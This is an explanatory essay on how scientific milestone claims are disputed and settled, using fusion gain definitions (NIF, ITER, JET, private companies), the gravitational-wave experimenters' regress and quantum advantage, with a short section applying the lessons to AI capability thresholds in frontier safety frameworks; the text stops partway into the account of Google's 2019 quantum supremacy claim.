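# How sciences settle disputed milestone claims, and what this means for AI capability thresholds

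## What makes a milestone claim disputable

A milestone claim is a public statement that a field, laboratory or company has reached a named point of achievement. Physicists have announced fusion ignition and the detection of gravitational waves, and AI companies now state which capability levels their models have or have not reached. Disputes over such claims often continue after the measurements are made, because two people can accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether the milestone has been reached.

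The fusion announcement of December 2022 is a simple case. Researchers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a small fuel target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026). The laser needed about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the yield was roughly 1% of the electricity used, as Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* reported. Whether the result was "breakeven" depends on whether the yield is compared with the energy the laser delivered or the electricity the facility consumed.

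### The parts of a claim

Judging a milestone requires a metric, meaning a quantity together with the rules for measuring it. In fusion, the metric is the ratio of energy out to energy in. That ratio has no definite value without a system boundary, which determines which inputs and outputs count. NIF's two results come from the same shot, with the boundary drawn around the target for one and around the building for the other.

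Many metrics also need a comparator, which is the rival method, earlier rate or reference period against which a result counts as an achievement. A quantum computer, for example, has an "advantage" only if it outperforms the best classical method for the same task. Similarly, the trials behind water fluoridation compared children's teeth in fluoridated and unfluoridated cities, as the social scientist Brian Martin describes in a survey of research on scientific controversies. A critic who accepts every dental record in such a trial can still object to the choice of cities.

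Sometimes researchers cannot test a capability or result directly, so they use a proxy test, a measurable task that stands in for it. AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring, often serve this purpose. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions under which a high score indicates a wider ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts that the benchmark's designers had in mind. It is often unclear whether the first condition holds, because training data may overlap with the test. The second is in doubt when a model's performance drops sharply after mild changes to the task, which suggests that the score reflected something narrower than the wider ability.

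### What people disagree about

Some disputes are about the data. Physicists on OPERA, a neutrino experiment, once interpreted their reported results as particles travelling faster than light, then revised that interpretation after someone found a disconnected cable in the apparatus. The BICEP2 team claimed to have found the signature of cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion in the early universe, but later retracted the claim, which rested on a rushed analysis. Boyd cites both among the field's instructive failures in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021). The OPERA dispute was about whether the measurement was sound, not what "faster than light" meant, and better checking settled it.

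A milestone claim can be disputed even when the data are clear, if people disagree about what the metric means. In August 2021, NIF fired a shot that *Quantum effects in plasmas* counts as the first to satisfy the Lawson criterion for ignition, the condition under which fusion reactions supply the heat that sustains the burn. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) describes the same shot as "hot-spot ignition" and the start of a spreading burn, but not as ignition under the US National Academies' definition, which requires the fusion yield to exceed the laser energy. NIF first met that definition in December 2022. Resolving the disagreement requires stating which definition is in use, and more measurements of the 2021 shot would not help.

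People can also accept the data and the definition but deny that the metric matters much. The officials who announced the 2022 result seem to have anticipated this objection. The American Institute of Physics noted that all the speakers avoided implying that ignition opened a simple path to practical energy. In the fluoridation dispute, this objection took a moral form. Even if fluoride reduces tooth decay, it does not follow that a government should put it in the water supply to treat individuals, or that dentists should make that decision.

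These disagreements are worth separating because they call for different remedies: a repeated measurement, an agreed definition, or an argument about priorities. In practice, people often raise them together. Opponents of fluoridation found methodological flaws in the trials, raised possible health hazards and objected to compulsory medication in the same campaign. Martin describes a long-standing approach in social science that splits such a controversy into a dispute over knowledge, which scientific method is supposed to settle, and a social dispute, which may continue indefinitely. Other scholars doubt that scientific method settles the dispute over knowledge so neatly, and their best-known evidence comes from the search for gravitational waves.

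### The experimenters' regress

General relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, much as accelerating charges give off radio waves and light. The effect is extremely weak, since the gravitational force between the electron and proton in a hydrogen atom is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ times the electrical force. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect the waves with a large aluminium bar, which he kept in a vacuum and isolated from ordinary vibration. A passing wave should make the bar vibrate, and crystals attached to the bar would turn the vibration into an electrical signal.

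Noise produces pulses too, and some of them will exceed any threshold an experimenter sets. Weber therefore looked for pulses that occurred at the same time in bars at different locations. He also compared the records with a time delay between them, to estimate how many coincidences would arise by chance. In 1969 he claimed to be seeing about seven peaks a day. Many physicists were sceptical, because a universe that produced so much gravitational radiation would burn itself up too soon. Six other groups ran their own detectors and found nothing. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a seminar summary of the best-known account of the episode, Weber criticised all six experiments, and his own critics found fault with five of them.

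That account is by Harry Collins, a sociologist who began fieldwork among these physicists in 1972. Collins argued that repeating the experiment could not, on its own, show whether the waves were there. Building a detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that a group has done it properly is that the detector gives the right result. But the dispute is about whether the right result is "waves" or "no waves". People end up judging the experiment by its result, which they can trust only if the experiment was done properly. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and restates it in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018).

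The argument does not apply to every difficult experiment. Collins had also studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. Even an experienced builder with good contacts in the field had great trouble making one work, but nobody doubted when it was working, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. The regress arises only when there is no such outside check, which is most likely with frontier claims.

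In interviews with Collins about how they had reached agreement on Weber, physicists mentioned, among other things, the experimenters' personality, intelligence, previous failures and nationality, and the prestige of their universities. Collins concluded that no set of purely scientific criteria was available. In his account, the physicist Richard Garwin played the decisive part, because his forceful publication persuaded others to see the negative results as a single body of evidence against Weber. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary report of a null result would have "sunk without trace".

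The philosopher of science Allan Franklin gives a very different explanation, set out in detail in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998, revised 2023). He relies mainly on calibration, which means checking that an instrument detects a known signal before trusting it on an unknown one. Weber's critics injected pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. They also ran his method on their own data, in case their usual method was hiding the waves, and still found nothing. The groups exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. Weber had admitted to a programming error that generated false coincidences, and had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were taken four hours apart.

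Collins replies that calibration need not have ended the argument. It works only if the substitute signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one would, and nobody had ever observed a gravitational wave. One researcher objected that an electrostatic pulse acts on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it, and tried to calibrate with a small rotating bar instead. Weber argued that if his analysis did worse on short test pulses but better on the actual signal, the actual signal might not consist of short pulses. But the critics had searched explicitly for longer pulses and found none. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing electrostatic calibration altogether. He also denies ever having claimed that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

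Franklin has the better case on the narrow question of Weber's results. The regress depends on there being no independent check, but one can recognise a faulty program, or a four-hour mismatch between two records, without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. As Feiten points out, the physicists' talk of reputation and nationality does not show that they had nothing better to go on. Collins's point about substitutes still holds. A calibration is only as good as the test signal's resemblance to the thing sought, and the same is true of any proxy test.

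Boyd suggests that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a signal other than the target. But it does depend on earlier procedures, which depend on others. Physicists end this chain by provisionally adopting some assumptions, which later results can force them to revise. This seems right, although it helps least with the first claim of its kind, when few later results exist.

Collins and Franklin have since moved closer together. In their 2016 paper, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, they agree that it is no longer possible to believe that scientists accept results without any social component. They still disagree about what particular physicists intended and about method. Collins relies on interviews from the time, while Franklin relies largely on published sources.

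### How controversies end

Scholars call the end of a controversy "closure". *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) warns that the ordinary term blurs an important difference between a final resolution and an ending that stops short of resolution or truth. A dispute may therefore be closed with a wrong answer or with no answer.

New evidence settled whether anyone could detect gravitational waves, but it took decades. After Weber, physicists made about half a dozen further claims with more sensitive detectors, but none was accepted. Then, on 14 September 2015, a new generation of instruments with arms four kilometres long registered a signal. The teams had prepared partly through "blind injections", fake signals secretly inserted into the data so that the scientists would practise their analysis. Collins, whose method forbids explaining scientists' beliefs by saying they are true,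 decided within days that this was "the real thing". He expects that physicists will now be able to judge a detector by whether it finds the waves. This puts them in the same position as the laser builders, so the regress is no longer a problem for them.

Other disputes end because people agree on a procedure. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps in a graph, and informally accepted any bump that stood three standard deviations above the background. Chance alone produces a bump that large in 0.27% of a graph's bins. Physicists were plotting so many graphs each year that false discoveries became fairly likely, so they raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which chance produces in only 0.0064% of bins. In a thousand bins of pure noise, the old threshold would yield two or three false bumps and the new one would usually yield none. With an agreed threshold,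 physicists don't have to renegotiate the standard for each new claim, although any single discovery may still be false.

Such procedures can also end an argument without answering the question. The US National Institutes of Health set up a programme of consensus conferences to deal with medical controversies. *Consensus Development in Biomedicine* (Markle and Chubin, 1987) studied the programme's conference on liver transplantation and concluded that the programme served to contain controversy rather than resolve it.

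Finally, a dispute can end because people stop listening to one side. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control or palliate cancer. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, published in 1979 and 1985, were negative. One reading is that the trials refuted the claim. Martin also sets out a rival reading, in which the trials relied on the Mayo researchers' own assumptions about how a cancer drug should work, and the dispute ended when Pauling lost a professional platform and the medical establishment blocked further trials. Something similar happened to Weber. By 1975 most of the explanations that might have rescued his results were no longer discussed, and one of his opponents saw "just no point" in building another detector like his. Losing interest is sometimes a sensible response to weak evidence, but from outside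 it can be hard to distinguish from exclusion.

### Milestones with duties attached

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company publishes which capabilities of its models would require which safeguards. Capability thresholds are the levels of capability that trigger those duties, and a determination is the formal decision that a model has or has not reached one. A determination is a milestone claim with duties attached. It needs a metric and often a comparator, it tends to rest on proxy tests, and people can dispute its data, meaning or importance, as they can with a fusion shot. Physicists gain credit for announcing ignition, but a company that declares a threshold crossed may face costs and delays. The company also has the best access to the evidence, so it can have a reason to find that evidence inconclusive. It may also have a reason to claim great capability, since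 such a claim is good advertising. Delay matters more for AI because a company that waits for certainty about a model may be deploying it in the meantime, whereas physics could wait the 46 years between Weber's announcement and an accepted detection.

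## Which energy counts in fusion gain

Fusion gain is the energy that fusion reactions release divided by the energy used to produce them. The amount used depends on where it is measured, because some energy is lost at every stage between the electricity supply and the fuel. One experiment can therefore have several gains, and in laser fusion the largest can be more than ten thousand times the smallest.

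### From the wall socket to the grid

A fusion power plant would first use electricity to run a heating system, which in a laser plant is the laser. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas), may heat the plasma with microwaves, radio waves or particle beams. All these systems waste some power. *Fusion Physics · Part 1* (Wurzel, 2026) gives an efficiency of 10% for some modern lasers and 60% for some radio-wave systems.

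The heating energy then enters a vacuum vessel, where the fuel absorbs part of it. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Fusion reactions add energy, and both the fusion energy and the heating energy eventually leave the vessel as heat. A steam turbine can turn roughly 30% to 40% of that heat into electricity. The plant sends some of the electricity back to its heating system and sells the rest.

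Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, define a separate gain for each boundary along this path. The innermost is fuel gain:

Q_fuel = fusion energy ÷ heating energy absorbed by the fuel

Scientific gain moves the boundary out to the vacuum vessel or, in laser fusion, to the target. Laser physicists usually call it target gain.

Q_sci = fusion energy ÷ heating energy delivered = η_abs × Q_fuel

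Here η_abs is the fraction of the delivered energy that the fuel absorbs. In magnetic fusion it is typically about 0.9, so the two gains are nearly equal and researchers often write "Q" for either. At NIF, the laser heats a small metal can, which emits X-rays that heat a fuel pellet, and the typical fraction for this arrangement is 0.009. The gain is therefore about a hundred times larger when calculated from the energy the fuel absorbs than from the energy delivered to the target.

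Wall-plug gain divides the fusion energy by the electricity that the heating system draws. Engineering gain goes one step further and counts only electricity on both sides:

Q_eng = electricity sent to the grid ÷ electricity fed back = η_elec × η_E × (Q_sci + 1) − 1

In this formula, η_E is the efficiency of the heating system and η_elec is the efficiency of the turbine. The "+ 1" accounts for the heating energy, which the plant also recovers.

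The formula shows why a scientific gain of one, called scientific breakeven, doesn't correspond to a working power plant. With a perfect heating system and a turbine that converts a third of the heat to electricity, a plant needs a scientific gain of 2 to power itself. With a 60% efficient heater it needs about 4, and with a 10% efficient laser about 29. For a practical plant, Wurzel and Hsu estimate that magnetic fusion needs a scientific gain of at least about 20 and laser fusion about 100. A plant could also work below breakeven if it recovered enough of its energy. If a machine could recover 95% of its output as electricity and reheat the plasma at 90% efficiency, it would have some power to sell at a scientific gain of 0.5.

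Even "engineering gain" has more than one definition. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013), a report from the US National Academies, divides the total electricity a plant produces by the electricity it uses to run itself. Wurzel and Hsu subtract the electricity the plant uses from the total before dividing, so their figure is lower by one. A plant that produces just enough to run itself has a gain of 1 by the Academies' definition and 0 by Wurzel and Hsu's.

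The Academies give the example of a plant with a 15% efficient laser, a 40% efficient turbine, a target gain of 150 and a surrounding "blanket" that multiplies the heat by 1.1. Multiplying these four numbers gives 9.9, which the report rounds to 10. Wurzel and Hsu's formula gives about 9 for the same plant. The Academies also count the power for the plant's auxiliary systems as input, which can widen the difference. A difference of one is minor for a good power plant, but when the gain is near zero, it can determine whether the plant has electricity to sell or has to buy it.

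### One shot at every boundary

For NIF's shot of December 2022, the gain at each boundary was as follows, with energies in megajoules (MJ).

| Boundary | Energy in | Energy out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | about 0.018 MJ absorbed | 3.15 MJ of fusion energy | about 170 |
| Target | 2.05 MJ of laser light | 3.15 MJ of fusion energy | 1.54 |
| Wall socket | about 300 MJ of electricity | 3.15 MJ of fusion energy | about 0.01 |
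| Grid, with an imaginary turbine | about 300 MJ of electricity | about 2.1 MJ of electricity | −0.99 (Wurzel and Hsu) or 0.007 (Academies) |

Two of these rows are estimates. The fuel row uses the typical absorbed fraction of 0.009 instead of a measurement from this shot. The last row assumes a turbine that converts 40% of the heat to electricity, though NIF doesn't have one. The 300 MJ is also approximate and probably too low, which would overstate the wall-plug gain. In *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, a talk on behalf of the team behind the shot, Kritcher (2023) puts the wall-plug energy at "more than" 300 to 400 MJ. At 400 MJ, the wall-plug gain falls to 0.8%.

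Researchers have a good reason to quote the target figure. NIF turned less than 1% of its electricity into laser light, and efficiency was not a design goal because the facility's main purpose is nuclear weapons research. A 10% efficient laser delivering the same light would have raised the wall-plug gain to about 0.15 without changing anything in the plasma. Scientific gain leaves out the laser engineering, so it measures the physics better, but it also omits most of what a power company would care about.

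NIF has since achieved a much higher target gain. On 7 April 2025, it released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. *National Ignition Facility Update*, a slide deck by NIF's director (Brunton, 2026), gives 2.05 MJ of laser light and a gain of 4.2 for the same shot. If the shot drew the same 300 MJ from the grid, its wall-plug gain was still under 3%.

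The yield of 8.6 MJ was still the record in March 2026, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026). By then, damage to the optics had forced NIF to limit its laser temporarily to 1.9 MJ. Brunton expected the laser to return to 2.05 MJ later that year and to reach 2.6 MJ after an upgrade in 2032, with yields above 30 MJ.

### Livermore's "breakeven" of 2013

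In the autumn of 2013, nine years before the laser shot that reached target breakeven, Livermore stated that a target had generated more energy than "the input energy of the imploding DT fuel" (deuterium and tritium), and called this scientific breakeven. This comparison excluded the laser energy that never reached the fuel.

*Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, a short note on a Princeton fusion site, disputed the name. It argued that for forty years researchers had defined gain relative to the external energy entering the reaction chamber, and breakeven as a gain of about one. It traced this usage to a 1972 *Nature* paper by John Nuckolls and colleagues, which introduced laser fusion gain as fusion energy divided by laser energy, and to a 1974 review that defined breakeven as the point where the two are equal. It also cited Livermore's own publications, which used the same definition.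 In 2007 Ed Moses, the head of the NIF project, had described the project's goal as producing more energy than the laser pulse contained and so "achieving scientific breakeven".

NIF's best target gain, the traditional measure, was 0.0078 as of 15 October 2013, about 125 times too small to reach one. That is compatible with Livermore's claim about the fuel. If the fuel absorbs around 0.9% of the laser energy, a target gain of 0.0078 corresponds to a fuel gain close to one. The exact fuel gain also depends on how the fuel's energy is counted. Laser physicists often divide by the energy the fuel contains just before ignition, whereas Wurzel and Hsu divide by the energy it absorbs.

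The result was a real advance. Steven Rose, a physicist at Imperial College London who wasn't involved, told Popular Science, in *National Ignition Facility Announces Record Amount Of Fusion Energy*, that the fusion reactions were "actually putting energy back into the gas". A laser target needs this self-heating to ignite. But the note was right about the name. The term had a settled meaning, which Livermore itself had used in its plans for NIF, and Livermore then applied it to an easier test. "Fuel gain above one" would have described the achievement without inviting the comparison.

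A more recent result shows how to report similar progress. In 2024, researchers at OMEGA, a smaller laser facility in Rochester, New York, reported a fuel gain above one. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, labels the result as fuel gain and also lists the experiment's scientific gain, 0.02.

### What counts as ignition

The 2021 dispute was about a different kind of boundary, between a plasma that needs outside heating and one that keeps itself hot. In deuterium–tritium fuel, each reaction produces a neutron and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle. The neutron usually escapes, but the alpha particle, which has about a fifth of the reaction's energy, can heat the fuel around it. The plasma also loses energy by radiation and conduction.

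In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out what a useful reactor would need. In a steady plasma, self-heating can balance the losses if the fuel is hot enough and its density multiplied by the time it holds its heat is large enough. Physicists now call the point where self-heating exceeds all losses the Lawson criterion. A plasma that reaches it has ignited, and its gain is infinite in principle because it needs no more outside heating. At about 300 million degrees, a steady deuterium–tritium plasma needs a density–time product of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre for a fuel gain of one, and 1.6 × 10²⁰ for ignition.

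The term "Lawson criterion" can refer to more than one threshold. Lawson's original calculation was for a useful reactor with an energy gain of 2, so Wurzel and Hsu recommend stating which Lawson criterion one means. Researchers also multiply density, confinement time and temperature into a "triple product", which is convenient for charts but doesn't correspond to one particular gain. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor time can make up for the wrong temperature.

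Laser fusion needs a further adjustment because its fuel isn't uniform. A hot spot forms in the centre of the pellet and must ignite the colder, denser fuel around it. One test uses the ratio of the energy that alpha particles have deposited in the hot spot by the moment of peak burn to the heat the spot contains. The burn should spread if this ratio is at least 1.4. With realistic values for NIF, meeting this test requires a density–time product three times the idealised figure.

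NIF's shot of 8 August 2021 passed a test of this type. It yielded more than 1.3 MJ, but its target gain was only about 0.7. Livermore's first announcement, as carried by R&D World, cautiously placed researchers "at the threshold of fusion ignition". A year later three peer-reviewed papers appeared, and *One year later* (Nuclear News, 2022) described the shot as having achieved "scientific ignition" while getting closer to gain. The physicists had a serious case for calling it ignition, since the hot-spot test marks a real change in how the fuel behaves, whereas a target gain of one is a round number with no special physical significance for the plasma. The same burn would have had a higher target gain if the metal can had absorbed the laser light more efficiently.

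In a 1997 review of the Department of Energy's laser fusion programme, the US National Academies found no consensus on what ignition meant and adopted their laser-energy definition. This was the stricter test for NIF because so little of the laser energy reaches the fuel that a target effectively has to ignite, and then burn well, before it can release as much energy as the laser supplied.

The stricter definition mattered for public accountability, because taxpayers and legislators were funding a facility with "ignition" in its name. An outside body had set the test twenty-four years before the shot, so neither the laboratory nor its critics could fit it to the result. An outsider could also check it by comparing two numbers, the yield and the laser energy. The hot-spot test depends on quantities that specialists have to infer, such as the share of alpha energy that stays in the spot. If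 Livermore had claimed ignition on that basis in 2021, the public would have had to trust the laboratory's model of its own experiment. The December 2022 shot ended the argument because it met "all definitions for ignition", in the words of Kritcher's slides.

Loose wording has persisted after the dispute ended. Evangelista's 2026 article for the laboratory defines ignition as energy output from a capsule exceeding "the energy input", without saying which input. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, was more careful at a public event that June, describing the breakthrough as more fusion energy than "the laser energy required to drive that experiment" (Council on Foreign Relations, *Science Fair Series*, 2026).

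### Breakeven without tritium

In one breakeven claim in magnetic fusion, the disputed quantity is the energy output. In the 1990s, researchers at JT-60U, a large Japanese tokamak, reported an "equivalent" gain above one using deuterium alone. Deuterium fuses with itself far less readily than with tritium, so the machine released only a small fraction of the energy used to heat the plasma. The researchers measured the plasma's temperature, density and confinement, and calculated from these how much energy a deuterium–tritium mixture would have released under the same conditions.

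This extrapolation is physically reasonable. It lets a laboratory test a plasma without handling radioactive tritium, and Wurzel and Hsu use the same conversion to put machines with different fuels on one chart. But it predicts the result of an experiment that nobody ran, and it assumes that the plasma would behave the same way with the new fuel and much stronger self-heating.

The teams at JT-60 and at the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, also adjusted the input. When they calculated the gain, they subtracted the heating power that was still raising the plasma's temperature and counted only the power that replaced losses. Suppose a plasma absorbs 20 megawatts, of which 5 are raising its temperature, and releases 10 megawatts of fusion power. Its gain is 0.5 before the subtraction and 0.67 after it. The correction helps to predict how a plasma would perform once it had settled,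 but it treats the plasma in a brief experiment as steady when it wasn't.

JET, which did use tritium, achieved its best scientific gain in 1997, listed as 0.64 in Wurzel and Hsu's compilation and still the tokamak record. In 2023 JET released 69 MJ of fusion energy in one experiment, the most any machine has released, but its gain was only 0.37. The 2023 experiments were designed to test long pulses, for which total energy was the better measure.

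Funders and researchers have since separated real gain from equivalent gain. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 chart of scientific gain includes only fusion energy that a machine actually released. The US Department of Energy's milestone programme for fusion companies lists the two separately, according to the *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026). One milestone is progress towards and beyond an equivalent gain of one, using deuterium. Another is a gain above one in the fuel the company intends to use for commercial power.

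### ITER's tenfold gain

ITER is an international tokamak under construction in southern France. Its designers intend it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain of ten. For years the project's descriptions of this goal suggested a much more ambitious one. One version of its website gave the aim as "to deliver ten times the power it consumes". In February 2016 the project promised on its home page 500 megawatts for "50 MW of input power" and called the machine the first fusion device to "create net energy".

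Steven Krivit, a journalist who runs the website New Energy Times, began to question these figures after asking scientists at JET about theirs. He had thought JET's record meant that it returned 67% of the power it used. He told WHYY, in *A fusion experiment promised to be the next step*, that the figure was about 1% when measured against all the electricity JET used. He found the same confusion about ITER in major newspapers and in *Nature*. He then attacked the project's public claims in *The ITER Power Amplification Myth* (Krivit, 2017).

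According to New Energy Times' *ITER True and False*, ITER's heating systems would need about 150 megawatts of electricity to put 50 megawatts into the plasma, and the whole facility would need about 300 megawatts. The gain is about 3.3 measured against the electricity used by the heating systems and 1.7 measured against the electricity used by the whole facility. If a turbine converted 40% of the 550 megawatts leaving the plasma, it would generate 220 megawatts of electricity. A plant like ITER would therefore generate 80 megawatts less than it used, which agrees with the best-case net loss in Krivit's *ITER's net loss*.

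ITER was not designed to generate electricity. According to its website, the machine will run in an experimental pattern that leaves little opportunity to generate power, so a steam turbine would not have been worth the cost. Commercial plants, according to the same site, will have to balance the electricity they send out against everything the facility consumes. Krivit accepts that ITER was designed only to produce a net gain across the plasma, but he complained that the public had heard something else.

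By November 2017 ITER had changed most of the statements he objected to, without announcing it, according to a New Energy Times notice that Kearney (2017) reposted. In the revised text, ITER promises a tenfold return "in its plasma" and says that the machine will not turn its heat into electricity. The European Commission had also said that ITER would produce significantly more energy than "required to operate the machine", and the UK Atomic Energy Authority had promised "net power". Krivit (2019), writing to a European commissioner, noted that both had since at least partly corrected their statements.

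Krivit was right about the wording, and the quiet corrections support him. The notice went too far in calling the project a hoax, because the scientific goal was genuine and the 300-megawatt figure was not secret. Krivit (2018), in *ITER Power Values*, traced the figure to a document from a 2001 hearing in the German parliament. It was hard to find, however. He reports that before 2017 the only official government website that clearly explained ITER's power balance was that of Japan's JT-60 group. Specialists could work out which power was being counted, but most readers had no reason to suspect that "input power" left out most of the input.

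Some ambiguity remains. In 2026 an ITER page still referred to 50 megawatts "injected in the systems that heat the plasma". Read literally, this phrase describes the electricity going into those systems, which is actually three times that amount.

### How companies word their claims

Private fusion companies have to persuade investors who may know little plasma physics, and several have published guides to their own vocabulary. The German company Proxima Fusion is the most explicit. Its *Talking About Q>1* (2025) says that the goal of the company's Alpha machine is scientific gain, the fusion power divided by the heating power entering the plasma over a representative period of steady operation. The company uses the phrase "more energy than it consumes" only for the whole plant, and otherwise prefers "net energy gain from fusion reactions". It also warns that a gain figure alone doesn't show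 how long the machine ran.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC, calls a scientific gain above one "net fusion energy". That phrase is easier to misread, but the company's *Fourth step on the path to fusion energy* draws the boundary at the edge of the plasma and says that equivalent gain "doesn't count". Its *Fifth step on the path to fusion energy* treats net electricity as a separate achievement, which no machine has reached. The company also avoids the term "engineering gain" as confusing, and defines it as fusion energy divided by the energy needed to run the whole plant, which matches neither of the definitions above.

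A boundary at the plasma's edge works well for a tokamak, where the plasma absorbs most of the energy that enters the vessel. The same boundary, applied literally to NIF, would give a gain of about 170 for the 2022 shot. Commonwealth Fusion Systems quotes the usual 1.5 for that shot, so in practice it puts the boundary at the target for lasers.

The same looseness is riskier at Pacific Fusion, an American company that plans to crush fuel targets with huge pulses of electric current. Its letter on milestones, *Clarity and transparency on the path to fusion energy*, defines scientific gain as fusion energy exceeding the energy "delivered to the fuel". Livermore's 2013 claim used nearly the same terms. The letter treats NIF as having reached scientific gain, which suggests that the company means energy delivered to the target, but the definition would allow a weaker result to qualify.

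Pacific Fusion is clearer about its next goal, "net facility gain", which it hopes to reach by 2030. The company's *A 1000x leap toward commercial fusion* uses the term to mean producing more fusion energy than all the energy stored in the system before a shot. That is much more demanding than target gain, although it leaves out any electricity lost while charging the system. The company uses "power gain" to mean producing more electricity than the plant uses, and says this would take a net facility gain of about 3 to 4.

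The letter also marks "scientific proof of concept" as achieved, because experiments at Sandia National Laboratories exceeded a triple product of 10²¹. Wurzel and Hsu caution against overinterpreting a Sandia result of that size. It appears level with a scientific gain of one on their chart, but that line assumes a temperature of about 20 kiloelectronvolts, and the plasma reached only 2.6. The experiment also used pure deuterium.

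A company can avoid reporting gain by claiming a record among a smaller group of rivals. In August 2026 the Californian company Fuse announced a record of 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, the most "by any commercial fusion company" (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from a deuterium–tritium reaction, the shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy. NIF's record is over two million times larger. Fuse openly limited the comparison to commercial companies, but a neutron count doesn't measure how much energy the machine used.

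### Naming the boundary and keeping several milestones

These disputes suggest that anyone who states a gain should state in the same sentence which energy they divided by. "A gain of 1.5" doesn't identify that energy, whereas "1.5 times the laser energy that reached the target" does, and is wrong only if the measurements are wrong. The sentence should also mention any substitute fuel used in the experiment and any part of the heating that the researchers subtracted. The same rule would help with any ratio that people treat as a milestone, including a claimed speed-up in AI research.

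It also helps to have several named milestones. When "breakeven" was the only one, Livermore had an incentive to apply the word to a fuel-based result, and ITER had an incentive to let a plasma gain sound like the gain of a whole power station. If fuel gain, scientific gain, facility gain and net electricity are separate milestones, a laboratory can take credit for the one it has reached. The US energy research agency ARPA-E used a similar system to award funding. According to the *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts* (2025), applicants had to enter at the highest milestone their type of machine had already reached and aim for a higher one. The lowest milestone was a theoretical analysis showing that net energy was possible, with up to $1 million available for reaching it. Up to $5 million was available for simulations of commercially relevant gains.

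A longer list of gain milestones gives publicists more to announce, and ranking them can make fusion development look like a series of ever larger gains. *Beyond power gain* (Donné, Cox and colleagues, 2025) argues that development doesn't follow such a sequence. Materials, fuel supply and engineering have to advance alongside the plasma, so the paper proposes separate categories of milestones for each. Other researchers want an "economic Q" to judge whether a plant would be financially viable (Physics World, *Researchers propose 'economic Q' metric for judging fusion power plant viability*). Such measures are useful as long as their names distinguish them from energy gain, because a machine can pass every energy test and still produce unaffordable electricity.

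## Which classical computation a quantum computer must beat

A fusion laboratory can calculate its gain from measurements on its own machine, but a claim of quantum advantage also depends on the best that ordinary, or "classical", computers can do. In *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, the physicist John Preskill (2012) looked forward to an era of "quantum supremacy", when controlled quantum systems would perform tasks that classical computers cannot.

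A team can time its quantum computer, but to show that no classical computer can do the same task as fast, it would have to rule out every program anyone might ever write. A mathematical proof that the task is hard for classical computers would settle the matter, but nobody has one for the tasks that quantum computers can run today. Preskill warned from the start that even factoring large numbers, which quantum computers should be able to do quickly, would not be a conclusive test, because nobody had proved that it is hard for classical computers. He also allowed that there might be clever classical simulations that nobody had found yet.

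In practice, a quantum computer has to beat the best classical method known when the claim is made. In *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, LaRose (2024) defines advantage in a way that requires the quantum computer to be faster than people believe any classical computer could be. Because algorithms and computers both improve, he calls advantage a moving target that can pass between quantum and classical computers.

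### Sampling from a random circuit

Google based its 2019 claim on a task called random circuit sampling. The task has little obvious practical use, but it suits a small, error-prone quantum computer and is very hard to simulate on a classical computer.

The machine holds information in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. The experimenters set every qubit to 0 and then run a circuit, which is a series of cycles. In each cycle they apply a randomly chosen operation to every qubit, followed by operations on neighbouring pairs, which link the qubits' states. After the last cycle they measure all the qubits and get a string of 0s and 1s. Running the same circuit again usually gives a different string. Some strings are more likely than others, in a pattern that depends on the circuit, and the task is to produce many strings that follow this pattern.

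The most direct classical method stores one number for every possible string. For 53 qubits, that means 2⁵³ numbers, or about nine quadrillion.

Errors build up in a quantum computer, so Google's machine gave the correct output only about once in 500 runs, as Preskill noted in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021). Physicists call this a fidelity of 0.2%. They estimate it with a "cross-entropy" score, which rises when the machine produces the strings most likely to come from the ideal circuit. A classical computation has to match only this low fidelity, and the most successful ones have exploited that.

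### From 10,000 years to 14 seconds

In October 2019, Arute, Arya and colleagues reported in *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* that Google's Sycamore chip had sampled a 53-qubit circuit a million times in about 200 seconds. They estimated that a state-of-the-art supercomputer would need about 10,000 years for the same task, and claimed a dramatic speed-up over "all known classical algorithms".

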